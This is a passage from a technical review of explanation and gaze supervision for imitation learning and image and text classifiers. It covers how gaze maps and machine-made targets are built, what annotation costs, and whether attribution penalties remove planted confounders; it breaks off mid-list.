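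Timing is harder to get right, because people take about 250 to 300 milliseconds to react to what they see. In one example from the game Breakout, running at 60 frames a second, the player moved the paddle left 287 milliseconds, or 17 frames, after the frame that prompted the move. Pairing each action with the image and gaze recorded at the same instant would therefore give the wrong reason for the move. Zhang and colleagues solved this by pausing the game at every frame until the player pressed a key, which also gave players time to look at everything they needed. In the game Frostbite, a simple position took one fixation (a moment when the eyes rest on one point) and 217 milliseconds, while a complicated one took a sequence of eye movements and 1,158 milliseconds.

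Players in this mode matched or beat world-record scores in eight games. But Banayeeanzade and colleagues found in preliminary experiments that plain behaviour cloning did poorly on the dataset, and they suspected that the play was suboptimal. They recorded their own games without the pause, at 10 to 20 frames a second, at which speed a normal reaction delay lasts about three to six frames. They told players to look only at the monitor, and discarded episodes in which a player got distracted or played badly.

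### From gaze points to a gaze map

A single gaze point is a poor target because it covers one pixel for one instant. For GABRIL, Banayeeanzade and colleagues build the map for frame i by adding up Gaussians for the frames around it:

ḡ_i = Σ_j α^|j| · N( (x_{i+j}, y_{i+j}), γ² · β^(−2|j|) · I ), for j from −k to k

N is a Gaussian centred on the gaze point recorded j frames away, and I is the identity matrix, which makes the blob round. The number γ sets the blob's standard deviation for the present frame. Because α and β are both below 1, blobs from more distant frames count less and spread wider. The final step rescales the sum to run from 0 to 1.

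For Atari, the settings are α = 0.7, β = 0.99 and γ = 15. A fixation three frames away has a weight of 0.7³ = 0.34 and a standard deviation of 15 / 0.99³ = 15.5 pixels, so nearly all of the decay comes from α. For driving, α is 0.8 and the same fixation has a weight of 0.51. The paper gives no value for k, but with α = 0.7 the weight is below 0.03 after ten frames, so extending the window further would change little.

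The sum gives more weight to places where the gaze stays. Suppose a player watches a stationary target for three frames, glances at the score for one frame, and returns to the target for three more. In the map for the middle frame, the score has a weight of 1 and the target has 2 × (0.7 + 0.49 + 0.34), or about 3.1. The map therefore marks the target most strongly, even though the player was looking at the score. This helps if the glance was accidental, but it would also suppress a quick look that decided the action.

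The map includes past frames because people remember what they have just seen, and the weights decay because objects move on or lose their relevance. Banayeeanzade and colleagues include future frames because people's eyes often land on an object shortly before it becomes important, and offline training makes those frames available. Including future frames also carries a risk. If a driver brakes and then checks the speedometer three frames later, the map for the braking frame includes the dashboard with a weight of 0.51, even though the glance, like the lamp, is an effect of braking.

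The width of the blobs matters as much as their timing. The table compares the settings for the current frame, assuming that widths given in pixels refer to pixels of the image the map is drawn on.

| Map | Standard deviation of one blob | Share of image width |
|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues, Atari | 1 of 44.6 visual degrees | 2% |
| Liang and colleagues, robot images | 10 of 256 pixels | 4% |
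| Gong and colleagues, driving | 15 of 320 pixels | 5% |
| Banayeeanzade and colleagues, driving | 30 of 320 pixels | 9% |
| Banayeeanzade and colleagues, Atari | 15 of 84 pixels | 18% |

Banayeeanzade and colleagues adjusted the width of the blobs by hand to allow for measurement error and for the size of the fovea, the part of the eye that sees sharply. Their Atari blobs are still about eight times as wide, relative to the screen, as the standard that Zhang and colleagues describe. A wide blob partly accounts for peripheral vision, but it also marks whatever is next to the object the player was watching.

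### Moving gaze between cameras

A robot policy often receives images from several cameras, while the person controlling the robot can look at only one screen. Pani and colleagues let the operator switch the screen between the left wrist camera, the right wrist camera and a fixed camera above. The tracker samples gaze 300 times a second. Because the screen shows the robot's own camera feed, each gaze point is already a position in an image that the policy will receive. The system then finds the corresponding position in the other two views:

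1. Before recording, the researchers use a chessboard pattern to calibrate the cameras and work out where each one is relative to the robot.
2. For each gaze point, the system combines the position in the image with the measured depth to find the point in three-dimensional space.
3. It projects that point into the other camera's image.
4. Errors in depth or in the wrist camera's position can shift the result, so a program called LightGlue matches visual details between the two images near the projected point and corrects it.
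5. If the depth is missing, the point falls outside the other image or the views overlap too little, the system uses a central prior, a target concentrated in the middle of the image.

The system combines the gaze points from a short time window into a heat map, which smooths out small, jittery eye movements. It then adds up the heat in each image patch, as described earlier.

To check the transfer, an annotator looked at the gaze point in one view and marked the same place in the other for 300 pairs of frames. The correction reduced the average error from 2.57 patches with geometry alone to 1.36 patches. The centre of the target still often lands in a neighbouring patch, which matters little for a large object such as a towel but more for a small one such as a button.

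Across five tasks, the transfer succeeded for 71.0% of the targets for the right wrist camera and 79.4% for the left. The rest were central priors, which contain no information about the expert and, when used alone, gave worse robot policies than training without a gaze loss. The annotator also checked only the geometry. A successful transfer marks the correct physical spot in a view that the operator was not watching at that moment, so the operator cannot have acted on details visible only in that view.

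For a separate set of simulated tasks, Pani and colleagues recorded the gaze of people who watched demonstrations on a screen. This gaze shows what an observer follows, but it cannot directly record why the robot moved, because the viewers did not choose its actions.

### How well does gaze track what matters?

Good evidence links gaze to the task. *Systematic Observation of an Expert Driver's Gaze Strategy* draws on earlier reviews to report that people's gaze patterns in natural behaviour are highly repeatable, both within and between individuals, and focus on relevant objects and places. For drivers, these include intersections, traffic and potential hazards.

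*Efficiently Guiding Imitation Learning Agents with Human Gaze* (Saran, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) compared human gaze with the attention of game-playing agents that had learned from rewards rather than by copying people. Human gaze was represented by maps from a model trained on it, and each agent was scored on how much of these maps its attention missed (lower is better). In all six games, the agent trained on that game had the lowest score. For Breakout it scored 2.09, against 3.80 for the best agent trained on another game. For Phoenix the gap was tiny, 3.55 against 3.59.

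This supports the idea that people look at things that help them play well, but it is not a strict test, because each game has its own layout. A fixed map of where things usually happen in Breakout might also beat an attention map from Ms. Pac-Man, much as a plain central map did well in VQA-HAT.

Saran and colleagues conclude that being looked at is a sufficient but not a necessary condition for a feature to be important. There is strong evidence that it is not necessary. Vater, Wolfe and Rosenholtz (2022), in *Peripheral vision in real-world tasks*, reviewed 60 papers and found that people use peripheral vision to monitor road edges, traffic signs and malfunctioning lights. According to *Unequal allocation of overt and covert attention in Multiple Object Tracking*, sports players often fix their eyes on a point between the areas that interest them and follow each area with peripheral vision.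 A gaze map would then highlight the point between those areas instead of the areas themselves.

Someone steering through a busy scene can't look directly at every relevant object, so they attend to some of them without moving their eyes. *Effects of an Active Visuomotor Steering Task on Covert Attention* explains that each eye movement takes time, during which a person is nearly blind, and each new fixation takes more time to process. Gaze data can also miss reasons that come from memory. A driver may keep to a speed limit because of a sign they passed a minute ago, and GABRIL's window of neighbouring frames will not reach back that far. Because people can act on things they are not looking at, Saran and colleagues do not penalise a network for attending to places where the person did not look.

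The assumption that looking at something is sufficient to make it a reason is weaker. *Error and discrepancy in radiology* describes an experiment in which 24 experienced radiologists searched scans for lung nodules. The last scan contained a picture of a gorilla 48 times the size of an average nodule. Twenty radiologists did not report it, although eye tracking showed that 12 of those 20 had looked directly at it. Their gaze maps would have marked the gorilla as a reason for a decision that it did not affect.

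In driving, too, a gaze record can miss the reason for an action. *Eye Tracking in Driver Attention Research* (Ahlström, Kircher and colleagues, 2021) describes a driver who intends to go straight across an intersection and looks right to check for traffic. The road is clear, but a cyclist leaving the intersection catches the driver's eye. The tracker records a look at the cyclist, who has no bearing on the decision. The reason to proceed is that the road is empty, so there is no object for the driver to look at. In another example, a driver looks over a shoulder and checks for overtaking cars with peripheral vision, while the eyes rest on the guardrail.

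An expert can also look at the wrong thing. Zhang and colleagues give an example from the game Freeway, in which the player guides a chicken across a road. The player was looking at a red car, and 205 milliseconds later a pink car hit the chicken, too soon for the player's eyes to move. The gaze map correctly shows what the player was attending to, but a policy trained to match it would learn to attend to the wrong car.

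Ahlström and colleagues propose classifying glances by their purpose, such as "checking for relevant traffic from right", instead of by the object the driver looks at. An analyst works out the purpose from the traffic rules, the road layout, the intended route and the earlier glances. Classifying by purpose would include the empty road in the target and leave out the cyclist. But it requires manual coding and judgement, so the researchers recommend checking that different analysts agree. It also loses the main advantage of gaze data, that the expert provides it without extra work.

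### A place is not a property

Even a perfect gaze map shows only where the expert looked, while a reason usually involves some property of what is there. A driver looks at a traffic light to see whether it is red or green, so the map can be the same in both cases. In the two-feature car, a policy with weights (4, 0) brakes at red, and one with weights (−4, 0) brakes at green. Both have gradients of the same size on the light and none on the lamp, so they score equally against a target that marks only the light. Hand marks, uncovered regions and object outlines have the same limitation.

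The action loss easily separates these two policies, because the expert never brakes for green, but it can't separate policies that rely on different properties if those properties always occur together. On an upright signal the red lamp is also the top lamp, so a policy could learn to brake when the top lamp is lit. That policy would match the expert's actions and the gaze map on every frame with an upright signal, but could still fail at a junction where the signal is mounted sideways.

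## How much annotation is needed, and can a machine supply it?

Marking reasons by hand takes an annotator's time for every example. Eye tracking adds almost no time to a demonstration, but it requires special equipment and a controlled setting.

### What existing datasets took to collect

For GABRIL, Banayeeanzade and colleagues recorded 1,160 minutes of Atari play, or about 77 minutes for each of 15 games, and 71 minutes of simulated driving, split into 200 demonstrations of about 21 seconds each. These totals exclude discarded episodes, so the sessions took longer. The researchers placed the eye tracker under a 23.8-inch monitor, 65 centimetres from the player. They acknowledge that gaze may be costly to collect and can be noisy when the expert works in an open environment.

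Recording gaze still takes far less time than marking frames by hand. The Atari recordings cover 19 hours of play, or between 0.7 and 1.4 million frames at 10 to 20 frames a second. Assuming an annotator needs ten seconds per frame, marking even 0.7 million frames would take more than 1,900 hours.

Pani and colleagues collected 12,000 robot demonstrations across 40 tasks from 20 people. At about 30 seconds each, the demonstrations total 100 hours, not counting the time spent calibrating equipment and resetting objects between attempts. Behaviour cloning needs the demonstrations anyway, so recording gaze accounts for only a small part of this work. However, the eye tracker has to run during the demonstrations, because nobody can track the demonstrator's gaze afterwards.

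*ERASER* (2019), a benchmark for language models that justify their answers, reports the measured time annotators took to highlight text and how much they were paid. They had to mark all the evidence in a document, not just enough to support the answer.

| Documents | Average time per document | Pay per document | Equivalent hourly pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 5 minutes | $0.71 | $8.50 |
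| Medical documents, marked by professionals | 31 minutes | $13.00 | $25 |
| Passages for yes/no questions | 21 minutes | $1.50 | $4.29 |

(The pay in the last row is low because the researchers underestimated how long the work would take.) At the rate for film reviews, highlighting the 1,600 training reviews that Zaidan and colleagues used would take 133 hours and cost about $1,130. Each medical document cost 18 times as much as a film review, so annotation becomes expensive when only a specialist can recognise the reason.

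An annotator could spend those hours labelling new examples instead, so highlights are worth paying for only if they improve a model more than the same time spent on labels. *ER-Test* (2022) describes an experiment designed to make this comparison. The researchers hired 178 crowd workers, estimated the time per annotation from a sample of 200 examples, and calculated how many examples each kind of annotation would yield within a fixed time budget. The equivalent experiment for a policy would compare gaze recording with extra demonstrations at equal cost. Banayeeanzade and colleagues vary the amount of gaze and the number of demonstrations, but do not make this comparison.

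### How many examples it takes to change a rule

Ross and colleagues tested this with images of 5 × 5 pixels in four possible colours. In one class, the four corner pixels match and the three pixels in the middle of the top row all differ from each other. In the other class, neither is true. Either rule therefore separates the classes perfectly. The network consistently learned the corner rule. Penalising its gradients on the corners made it switch to the top-row rule, but this took about 1,000 annotated images, or 5% of the dataset. Across a wide range of settings in between, the network used a mixture of both rules.

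Fifty annotated images, about 0.2%, were enough when every minibatch, the group of examples behind one training update, included some of them. This condition may have mattered because a minibatch held 256 images. With 50 annotated images scattered at random among about 20,000, roughly half of the updates would include no annotation and so would not penalise the corner rule.

However, the 50 images don't measure human effort, because the corners were irrelevant in every image and one line of code could have marked them all. A traffic light moves around the frame as the car drives, so a policy also has to learn from the annotated frames what to look for in the others.

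Annotation also reduced the number of labelled images needed. With a mask that penalised everything except the corners, the network reached 95% accuracy from fewer than 100 images, compared with almost 10,000 without a mask. But penalising only the corners lowered accuracy on small datasets. Ross and colleagues suggest that the remaining rule is harder to learn, because four corners can match in only 4 ways, while three pixels can differ in 24. Similarly, a policy that can't use the dashboard lamp, which is easy to detect and always in the same place, may need more driving data to learn about traffic lights.

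### Boxes on 25 photographs

Rao, Böhle and colleagues (2023), in *Studying How to Efficiently and Effectively Guide Models with Explanations*, tested partial and imprecise annotation on ordinary photographs. They fine-tuned networks to name the objects in pictures from two standard collections, PASCAL VOC 2007 and MS COCO 2014. The attribution targets were rectangular boxes around the objects. They say boxes take much less work to draw than exact outlines, though they give no times for either.

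They compared four losses, including a new one, the Energy loss, which maximises the share of positive attribution inside the box:

EPG = Σ M·A⁺ / Σ A⁺

A⁺ is the positive attribution of a pixel, M is 1 inside the box and 0 outside, and both sums run over the whole image. (EPG stands for "energy-based pointing game".)

With boxes on 1% of the VOC training images (25 pictures), this share rose by up to 23 percentage points, while the F1 score, a measure of classification quality, fell by 0.3 points. With boxes on 10% of the images, the results were close to those with full annotation. But boxes on 25 pictures improved the overlap between the box and the area of strong attribution by at most 1.4 points, and F1 fell by 2.5. A few boxes can therefore move attribution onto an object without making it cover the object.

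Rao and colleagues enlarged the boxes by 10%, 25% and 50% to imitate careless annotation. Results with the Energy loss barely changed, but results with an older loss, L1, got steadily worse. L1 rewards a model for spreading its attribution evenly over the box, so when the box around a horse is enlarged, L1 also rewards attribution to the grass. Under the Energy loss, a model that relies only on the horse gets a perfect score with either box.

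The Energy loss tolerates loose boxes because it doesn't depend on how attribution is distributed inside them, so it can't correct reliance on a confounder inside the box. The test also only enlarged correct boxes, so it didn't measure how much harm a box around the wrong object does.

Rao and colleagues also checked whether a few boxes can change a model's predictions. In the Waterbirds-100 dataset, every training picture shows landbirds on land and waterbirds on water, but the test pictures mix them. Boxes on a random 1% of the training images gave these accuracies, averaged over four runs:

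| Task and training | Waterbirds on land | All test images |
|---|---|---|
| Classify the bird, no boxes | 43.4% | 68.7% |
| Classify the bird, L1 loss | 51.1% | 69.5% |
| Classify the bird, Energy loss | 56.1% | 71.2% |
| Classify the background, no boxes | 56.6% | 80.1% |
| Classify the background, L1 loss | 58.8% | 82.2% |
| Classify the background, Energy loss | 62.8% | 83.6% |

For the background task, the researchers reversed the mask and treated the area outside the box as relevant. The improvement in both directions is good evidence that the boxes influenced which feature the model used. But 56.1% is not far above the 50% expected from guessing, so the boxes reduced the model's reliance on the background without eliminating it.

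### Gaze for a fifth of the recordings

Banayeeanzade and colleagues trained policies for two games, Seaquest and DemonAttack, on all the recorded actions but only part of the gaze data. They report that GABRIL still performed reasonably well with 20% of the gaze data, or about 15 minutes at the average recording time per game.

This result probably can't be generalised to all 15 games. With full gaze data and no added confounder, GABRIL improved on behaviour cloning by 53% in DemonAttack and 33% in Seaquest, its two largest gains. A fifth of the gaze data may not be enough in games where the full set barely helps. The published plots also show the standard deviations at a fifth of their real size, to make the curves easier to read, so the results look more certain than they are.

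### How a vision-language model chooses the objects

AutoFocus-IL, the method of Gong and colleagues, needs no eye tracker and works on existing recordings. It builds the target in five steps:

1. A vision-language model, Qwen2.5-VL, receives frames sampled evenly from the whole demonstration. It writes a summary of the task, the surroundings and the potential risks, and lists the objects that could appear.
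2. An object detector, Grounding DINO, searches every frame for the listed objects. A matching algorithm links overlapping boxes in consecutive frames, so that each object keeps one identity.
3. The software divides the demonstration into segments, with a new segment wherever an object appears or disappears.
4. For the first frame of each segment, the vision-language model receives the image, the summary, the list of objects and the expert's action. It selects the objects that are important for deciding on that action, and the software drops the others for the whole segment. If the model reports that an important object is missing from the list, the detector searches again.
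5. The software places a Gaussian blob at the centre of each selected object and adds fainter, wider blobs for its positions in the previous four frames.

The first step includes a summary because relevance depends on the task. A carrot matters if the robot has to pick it up, but not if the robot is dicing a tomato next to it. The fourth step makes finer distinctions, such as keeping a pedestrian who is on the road but excluding one who is on the pavement.

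The software builds the map much as GABRIL builds a gaze map, but it uses object centres instead of gaze points and no future frames. For driving, a position in the current frame has a weight of 1 and a standard deviation of 15 pixels, while a position from four frames ago has a weight of 0.24 and a standard deviation of 37 pixels. A distant traffic light gets a blob of the same width as a nearby lorry. For a single stationary object, the map's value is about 0.05 at 60 pixels from the centre, so if a lorry fills half of the 320-pixel frame, the values at its sides are almost as low as the background's.

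The training loss is

L = L_BC + λ‖(1 − g) ⊙ ψ²‖

where L_BC is the behaviour-cloning loss, ψ is the encoder's activations, g is the finished map and ⊙ multiplies them pixel by pixel. The penalty applies where the map is low, and the encoder can respond as it likes to the selected objects. GABRIL's loss instead trains the shape of the activations to match the gaze map.

### Driving and robot results

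Gong and colleagues trained driving policies on GABRIL's recordings, which include human gaze, and compared AutoFocus-IL with six methods that use that gaze. The table shows the simulator's driving score, which combines success, safety and efficiency, and includes the best gaze method in each column. The columns marked "icons" are for a version that has symbols for the previous action at the top of each frame. The symbol for braking is a red circle, much like the lamp on the dashboard.

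| Method | Seen routes | Unseen routes | Seen routes, icons | Unseen routes, icons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour cloning | 47.8 | 12.2 | 32.8 | 8.8 |
| GRIL (gaze) | 50.1 | 21.9 | 44.3 | 16.6 |
| AGIL (gaze) | 53.9 | 28.7 | 33.9 | 21.9 |
| GABRIL (gaze) | 55.2 | 19.9 | 40.7 | 19.7 |
| AutoFocus-IL | 62.4 | 30.2 | 44.7 | 26.8 |
| AutoFocus-IL, current frame only | 49.8 | 16.0 | 34.9 | 12.6 |

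AutoFocus-IL clearly beats behaviour cloning. Its average score across the four settings is 41.0, against 25.4. (Gong and colleagues report an improvement of 104%, which matches the average of the four percentage gains and so gives most weight to the settings where behaviour cloning scored lowest.)

The advantage over human gaze is much less certain. AutoFocus-IL leads the best gaze method by 7.1, 1.5, 0.4 and 4.9 points, but its standard errors are between 2.8 and 3.9 points, and each score comes from only 20 test drives. The paper reports a lead of more than 1.7 points on unseen routes, slightly more than the plotted scores support. A poor implementation of GABRIL is unlikely to explain AutoFocus-IL's lead, because all four GABRIL researchers also worked on AutoFocus-IL.

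AutoFocus-IL and GABRIL also differ in the target and the loss, so we can't tell from their scores whether the model's choice of objects is better than human gaze. Another reason for doubt is that without the blobs from earlier frames (last row), AutoFocus-IL averages 28.3, only 2.9 points above behaviour cloning, and at least one gaze method beats it in every column. The vision-language model selected the objects in both versions, so most of the gain depends on how the software turns them into a map. The earlier frames fill in objects that the detector has missed and widen the blobs. A fair test would train the same network with the same loss on gaze maps and on machine-made maps.

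Gong and colleagues also varied the share of frames with a target. Driving scores rose until the share reached about 75%, then levelled off. This share is far higher than the 20% for GABRIL or the 1% for Rao and colleagues, but the three experiments measure different things. A classifier can move its attribution onto objects after training on a few boxes and still need many more to improve its decisions.

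The robot experiments used a WidowX arm with one camera and 100 demonstrations per setting. The cluttered versions had irrelevant objects in the background.

| Task | AutoFocus-IL | Behaviour cloning |
|---|---|---|
| Lift a carrot | 7 of 10 | 5 of 10 |
| Lift a carrot, cluttered | 7 of 10 | 1 of 10 |
| Pull a pot | 8 of 10 | 2 of 10 |
| Pull a pot, cluttered | 6 of 10 | 0 of 10 |

The total of 28 successes against 8 is a large difference even for so few trials, although the two extra successes on the plain carrot task could easily be chance. Gong and colleagues did not include a gaze baseline because they considered the equipment and the transfer to the robot's camera impractical. The experiment therefore shows that a machine-made target can help, but not that it can match a human one. The detector failed to find the robot's gripper, so the researchers fine-tuned a second detector for it.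 Fine-tuning normally requires labelled images, which means a new robot may still need some human annotation.

### Masks from a model that does not know the task

A simpler option is a general segmentation model, which divides any image into regions without identifying which ones are relevant. Hong, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *From Attribution to Action*, tried this with the Segment Anything Model on eight image-classification datasets. Compared with training without an explanation loss, accuracy fell on six of the datasets and by an average of 0.7 points across all eight, although the paper says the masks improved performance. Targets made from the brightness of each pixel, which contain no information about objects, lowered accuracy by an average of 0.4 points. The segmentation model sometimes marked the surroundings instead of the object, which may explain the poor results.

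Hong and colleagues' own method trains a second network, the masker, alongside the classifier. The masker learns to mark regions that let the classifier recognise the correct class, and the classifier then learns to match its attributions to those regions. This raised accuracy on six of the eight datasets. But the masker learns what is relevant only from the images and their labels, so it can't identify a confounder that always accompanies the right answer. If a masker were trained on the two-feature car with weights (2, 2), nothing in its training would lead it to mark the light rather than the lamp.

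### What a machine-made target leaves out

The vision-language model in AutoFocus-IL has knowledge from outside the recordings, such as what traffic lights are for, which is its main advantage over a masker trained on the same data. It can also mark several objects at once, including those a driver monitors with peripheral vision, and it does not reproduce an accidental glance at the speedometer.

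The action is the only information the vision-language model receives about the expert's decision. Suppose two drivers brake in the same scene, one because of the red light and the other because of a pedestrian. The model receives the same image and the same action for both, so it has no basis for giving them different maps. Gaze might distinguish the two drivers. The model's selection is closer to a highlighted phrase than to an eye-tracking record, because it justifies a decision after the fact, and the model did not make that decision.

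This may not matter for ordinary driving, where general knowledge covers most of the reasons for braking. It matters more when the expert relies on knowledge that the vision-language model lacks. If a specialist reacts to a faint sign of trouble, the model might attribute the action to a more obvious object nearby. Training would then penalise the policy for using the sign the specialist noticed. Because the same model annotates every recording, an error about what matters could also affect the whole dataset, whereas mistakes by different human annotators are more likely to vary.

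Gong and colleagues identify another weakness in judging only the first frame of each segment. If a pedestrian is standing on the pavement when the segment begins, the model may reasonably drop them from the map. If the pedestrian then steps into the road, they stay off the map, because a new segment begins only when the set of visible objects changes.

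## Does the method remove a known wrong feature from a classifier?

Classifiers allow a cleaner test of explanation supervision than policies, because an experimenter can plant a confounder in the training data, mark exactly where it is, and test the model on data where it is missing or misleading. If the penalty works, accuracy on those data should rise to that of a model trained without the confounder.

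### Grey patches and flower measurements

Ross and colleagues ran two experiments in 2017 whose design later tests followed. The first uses Decoy MNIST, which they made by adding a grey patch of 4 × 4 pixels to a randomly chosen corner of every image in MNIST, a standard collection of small images of handwritten digits. In the training images, the brightness of the patch is 255 − 25y, where y is the digit, so a 0 has a white patch (255) and a 9 has a dark one (30). In the test images, the brightness is random.

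A small network reached 99.6% accuracy in training but only 55% in the test. The same network reached 96% in the test when the digits had no patches. Penalising the input gradients on the patch pixels brought test accuracy back to this baseline. (Guessing would give about 10%, so even the misled network had learned a good deal about the digits.)

The second experiment, Iris-Cancer, uses 100 examples that each combine 30 measurements from a breast cancer dataset with four measurements of an iris flower. Each iris species always appears with the same diagnosis. Average test accuracy over 350 random splits was 92%, but it fell to 81% when Ross and colleagues removed the flower measurements from the test data. With a penalty on the four flower features, accuracy was nearly identical with and without them.

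The patch test is the harder of the two because random patches give the network false evidence, while removing the flower measurements only takes evidence away. A model may rely on a confounder whenever it is present and still classify well without it, so a test that only removes the confounder can underestimate that reliance.

### Six correction methods compared

Friedrich and colleagues later compared six correction methods on the same data. Three penalise attributions on the confounder. One computes these attributions from input gradients, another from influence functions, and the third with Grad-CAM, which builds a coarse heat map from the activations and gradients of a late convolutional layer. A fourth method, CDEP, penalises a separate estimate of how much the marked region contributes to the output. HINT rewards attribution on the right region, and the counterexample method adds altered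 copies of the images to the training set.

The experiment used Decoy MNIST, Decoy Fashion-MNIST (a version with pictures of clothing), and ISIC19, a collection of skin-lesion photographs. Some of the ISIC19 photographs have a coloured patch next to the lesion, which was not added for the experiment. The table gives test accuracy, averaged over five runs.

| Training | Decoy MNIST | Decoy Fashion-MNIST | ISIC19 |
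|---|---|---|---|
| Data without grey patches | 98.8% | 89.1% | – |
| No correction | 78.9% | 58.3% | 88.4% |
| Penalty on input gradients | 98.8% | 89.4% | 88.1% |
| Penalty on Grad-CAM | 97.4% | 78.6% | 88.4% |
| Penalty on influence functions | 99.1% | 87.6% | 80.3% |
| CDEP | 97.1% | 76.7% | 87.9% |
| HINT | 96.6% | 58.2% | 87.7% |
| Counterexamples | 98.9% | 87.7% | 87.5% |

All six methods work on the digits, but their results differ on the clothing. There, the plain gradient penalty recovers all the lost accuracy, while the Grad-CAM penalty recovers about two thirds. A Grad-CAM map must be enlarged to the image's size, which may make it too imprecise for a patch of 4 × 4 pixels. CDEP recovers slightly less than the Grad-CAM penalty. On the digits, it gained almost as much from masks over arbitrary pixels as from the correct masks, so its results are weak evidence that the annotation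 helps.

HINT does not help with the clothing. Friedrich and colleagues suspect that rewarding the right region is not enough to overcome the confounder. However, HINT raised accuracy by 21 points on the same images when they gave it only half of each mask, so rewards can work on this dataset. It is unclear why rewards failed with complete masks.

Friedrich and colleagues also measured how much of the confounder's area the attribution maps highlight. On Decoy MNIST, the gradient penalty reduced this share from 23.1% to 0.0% when measured with input gradients, the attribution it trains. The share fell only from 38.7% to 13.3% when measured with Grad-CAM, and from 59.8% to 32.1% with LIME. The network therefore looks fully corrected only when it is evaluated with the same kind of attribution used in training. HINT raised accuracy on the digits to 96.6%, but it also raised the highlighted share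 from 38.7% to 46.8% when measured with Grad-CAM, the attribution it trains.

No method improved accuracy on ISIC19, but the Grad-CAM penalty reduced the highlighted share of the coloured patches from 35.2% to 0.9% when measured with Grad-CAM, and from 63.6% to 34.7% when measured with LIME. Friedrich and colleagues take this as evidence that the correction worked even though accuracy stayed the same. But they had excluded photographs with patches from the test set, so test accuracy may not reveal whether a network uses the patches as a shortcut. Such a network could still classify the remaining photographs by the lesion. A stronger test would add patches to photographs of the class that normally lacks them.

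Engineers often discover a confounder only after training. Friedrich and colleagues tested this case by training networks for 50 epochs (passes through the training data) on the images with grey patches before switching on the correction. Four of the six methods restored test accuracy, but CDEP and the penalty on influence functions did not.

### A confounder in laboratory images

In *Making deep neural networks right for the right scientific reasons* (2020), Schramowski, Stammer and colleagues trained a network to tell whether a disc of sugar beet leaf came from a healthy plant or one infected with a fungus. They used hyperspectral images, which record many more wavelengths than a colour photograph. The network reached 99% balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracies on the two classes. This was suspicious because only about half of the infected samples had visible spots. The researchers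 inspected Grad-CAM attribution maps and found that the network was using the agar gel around the leaf.

Schramowski and colleagues then applied Ross and colleagues' penalty to the gradients of the last convolutional layer and marked the background as irrelevant. To check the result, they replaced the background in the test images with a uniform value, which they calculated in two ways.

| Background in the test images | No correction | With the penalty |
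|---|---|---|
| Original | 99% | 95% |
| Average of the background regions | 81% | 87% |
| Average of the whole image | 50% | 82% |

The last row is strong evidence that the penalty changed what the network uses, because the uncorrected network's 50% is no better than guessing. But the corrected network also loses 8 to 13 points when the background changes. It may still use the agar somewhat, or the artificial background may disrupt it in another way. The result of such a test also depends heavily on the replacement value, since the uncorrected network scores 81% with one value and 50% with another.

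The corrected network scored four points lower on the original images, so someone choosing by ordinary test accuracy would pick the network that relies on the agar. With ordinary colour images, the penalty lowered accuracy from 89% to 87% without fully removing the reliance on the background.

The same paper describes a confounder in PASCAL VOC, where many photographs of horses have a source tag in the bottom left corner. After training with a penalty on the tag, the network's attribution maps no longer highlighted it, but test accuracy fell from 78% to 73%. Some test photographs also have the tag, so the network may have lost a shortcut that works on the test set. The penalty could also have damaged the network's ability to recognise horses. Testing on photographs without the tag, or with the tag moved to photographs of other animals, would distinguish these explanations.

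### Punctuation that gives away the answer

The strictest recent test, *BERT, are you paying attention?* (Herrewijnen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026), reverses the confounder. It used two language models, BERT and DeBERTa, and 500 film reviews. The researchers changed the punctuation in a quarter, half or three quarters of the training reviews so that positive reviews had only exclamation marks and negative ones only question marks. They then trained the models' attention to match the phrases annotators had highlighted as reasons for the verdict.

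One set of test reviews had the same association as the altered training reviews, another had it reversed, and a third had ordinary punctuation. The table gives F1 scores, averaged over three runs, for the reversed and ordinary sets at the highest share of altered training reviews. The rows with highlights use a squared-error loss for BERT and an absolute-error loss for DeBERTa.

| Model and training | Reversed, 25% altered | Reversed, 50% altered | Reversed, 75% altered | Ordinary, 75% altered |
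|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, no attention loss | 0.07 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.55 |
| BERT, human highlights | 0.27 | 0.07 | 0.01 | 0.83 |
| DeBERTa, no attention loss | 0.51 | 0.16 | 0.05 | 0.88 |
| DeBERTa, human highlights | 0.73 | 0.30 | 0.37 | 0.94 |

An F1 score of 0.00 means that BERT got every reversed review wrong, which is far worse than guessing. The highlights helped both models, and with these losses they helped more than randomly chosen words did. In BERT's last row, the score on ordinary punctuation rose from 0.55 to 0.83, but the score on reversed punctuation stayed at almost zero. A test with ordinary punctuation alone would therefore have made the correction look successful. BERT probably learned more about the words that express an opinion and used them when the punctuation was uninformative, but still followed the punctuation whenever the two disagreed.

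The form of the target may be part of the problem. Herrewijnen and colleagues give highlighted words a value of 1 and all others 0, then apply a softmax, so an unmarked word or punctuation mark gets e⁰/e¹, or 37%, as much attention as a highlighted word. This target therefore trains the model to keep some attention on punctuation. That can't be the whole explanation, since a different loss that penalised all attention to unmarked words also left BERT at 0.23, 0.00 and 0.00 on the reversed reviews.

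A larger λ made the highlights more effective on reversed reviews. This change did not show up in the results from SHAP, a method applied after training to estimate each word's contribution to a prediction. On datasets without planted punctuation, training attention on the highlights did not bring SHAP's explanations closer to them either, and training attention on random words often improved accuracy just as much.

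### Object outlines on ordinary images

Two other methods from 2026 use outlines of the relevant object and discourage the classifier from relying on anything outside them, so they don't need a list of wrong features.

In *CAMAL* (2026), Hundal, Dong and colleagues add the term λ(β − α) to the loss, where α is the average Grad-CAM attribution inside the outline and β is the average outside it. They trained six networks on each of three datasets, which contained breast ultrasound images, pet photographs and flower photographs. The added term moved attribution into the outline. For a ResNet trained on the pet photographs, for example, the overlap between attribution and the outline rose from 10.8% to 67.2%. Test accuracy was higher than with plain training in 16 of the 18 combinations of network and dataset, and the average gain across all 18 was 3.1 points.

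A second comparison makes it doubtful that the accurate outlines produced this gain. Hundal and colleagues also trained the networks on rough regions from CLIP, a general model that links images with text. These networks' attributions overlapped the true outlines by at most 12.5%. Even so, the accurate outlines gave higher accuracy in only half of the 18 combinations, and the average advantage was about one point. Hundal and colleagues conclude that the main benefit may be better attribution rather than better performance.

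They also blacked out the pixels with the highest attribution and found that the networks' confidence fell faster than it did after plain training. This shows that the highlighted pixels matter to the output, but the networks may still use the background too, because blacking out a whole cat would reduce the confidence of most pet classifiers. In four scenarios based on the video game Doom, agents trained with the extra term earned a higher average return than those trained without it, but the difference was not statistically significant.

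Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Where Not to Learn*, argue that gradients and Grad-CAM are poor guides to what a network uses. They find the evidence by showing the network parts of the image:

1. The software divides the image into 50 regions.
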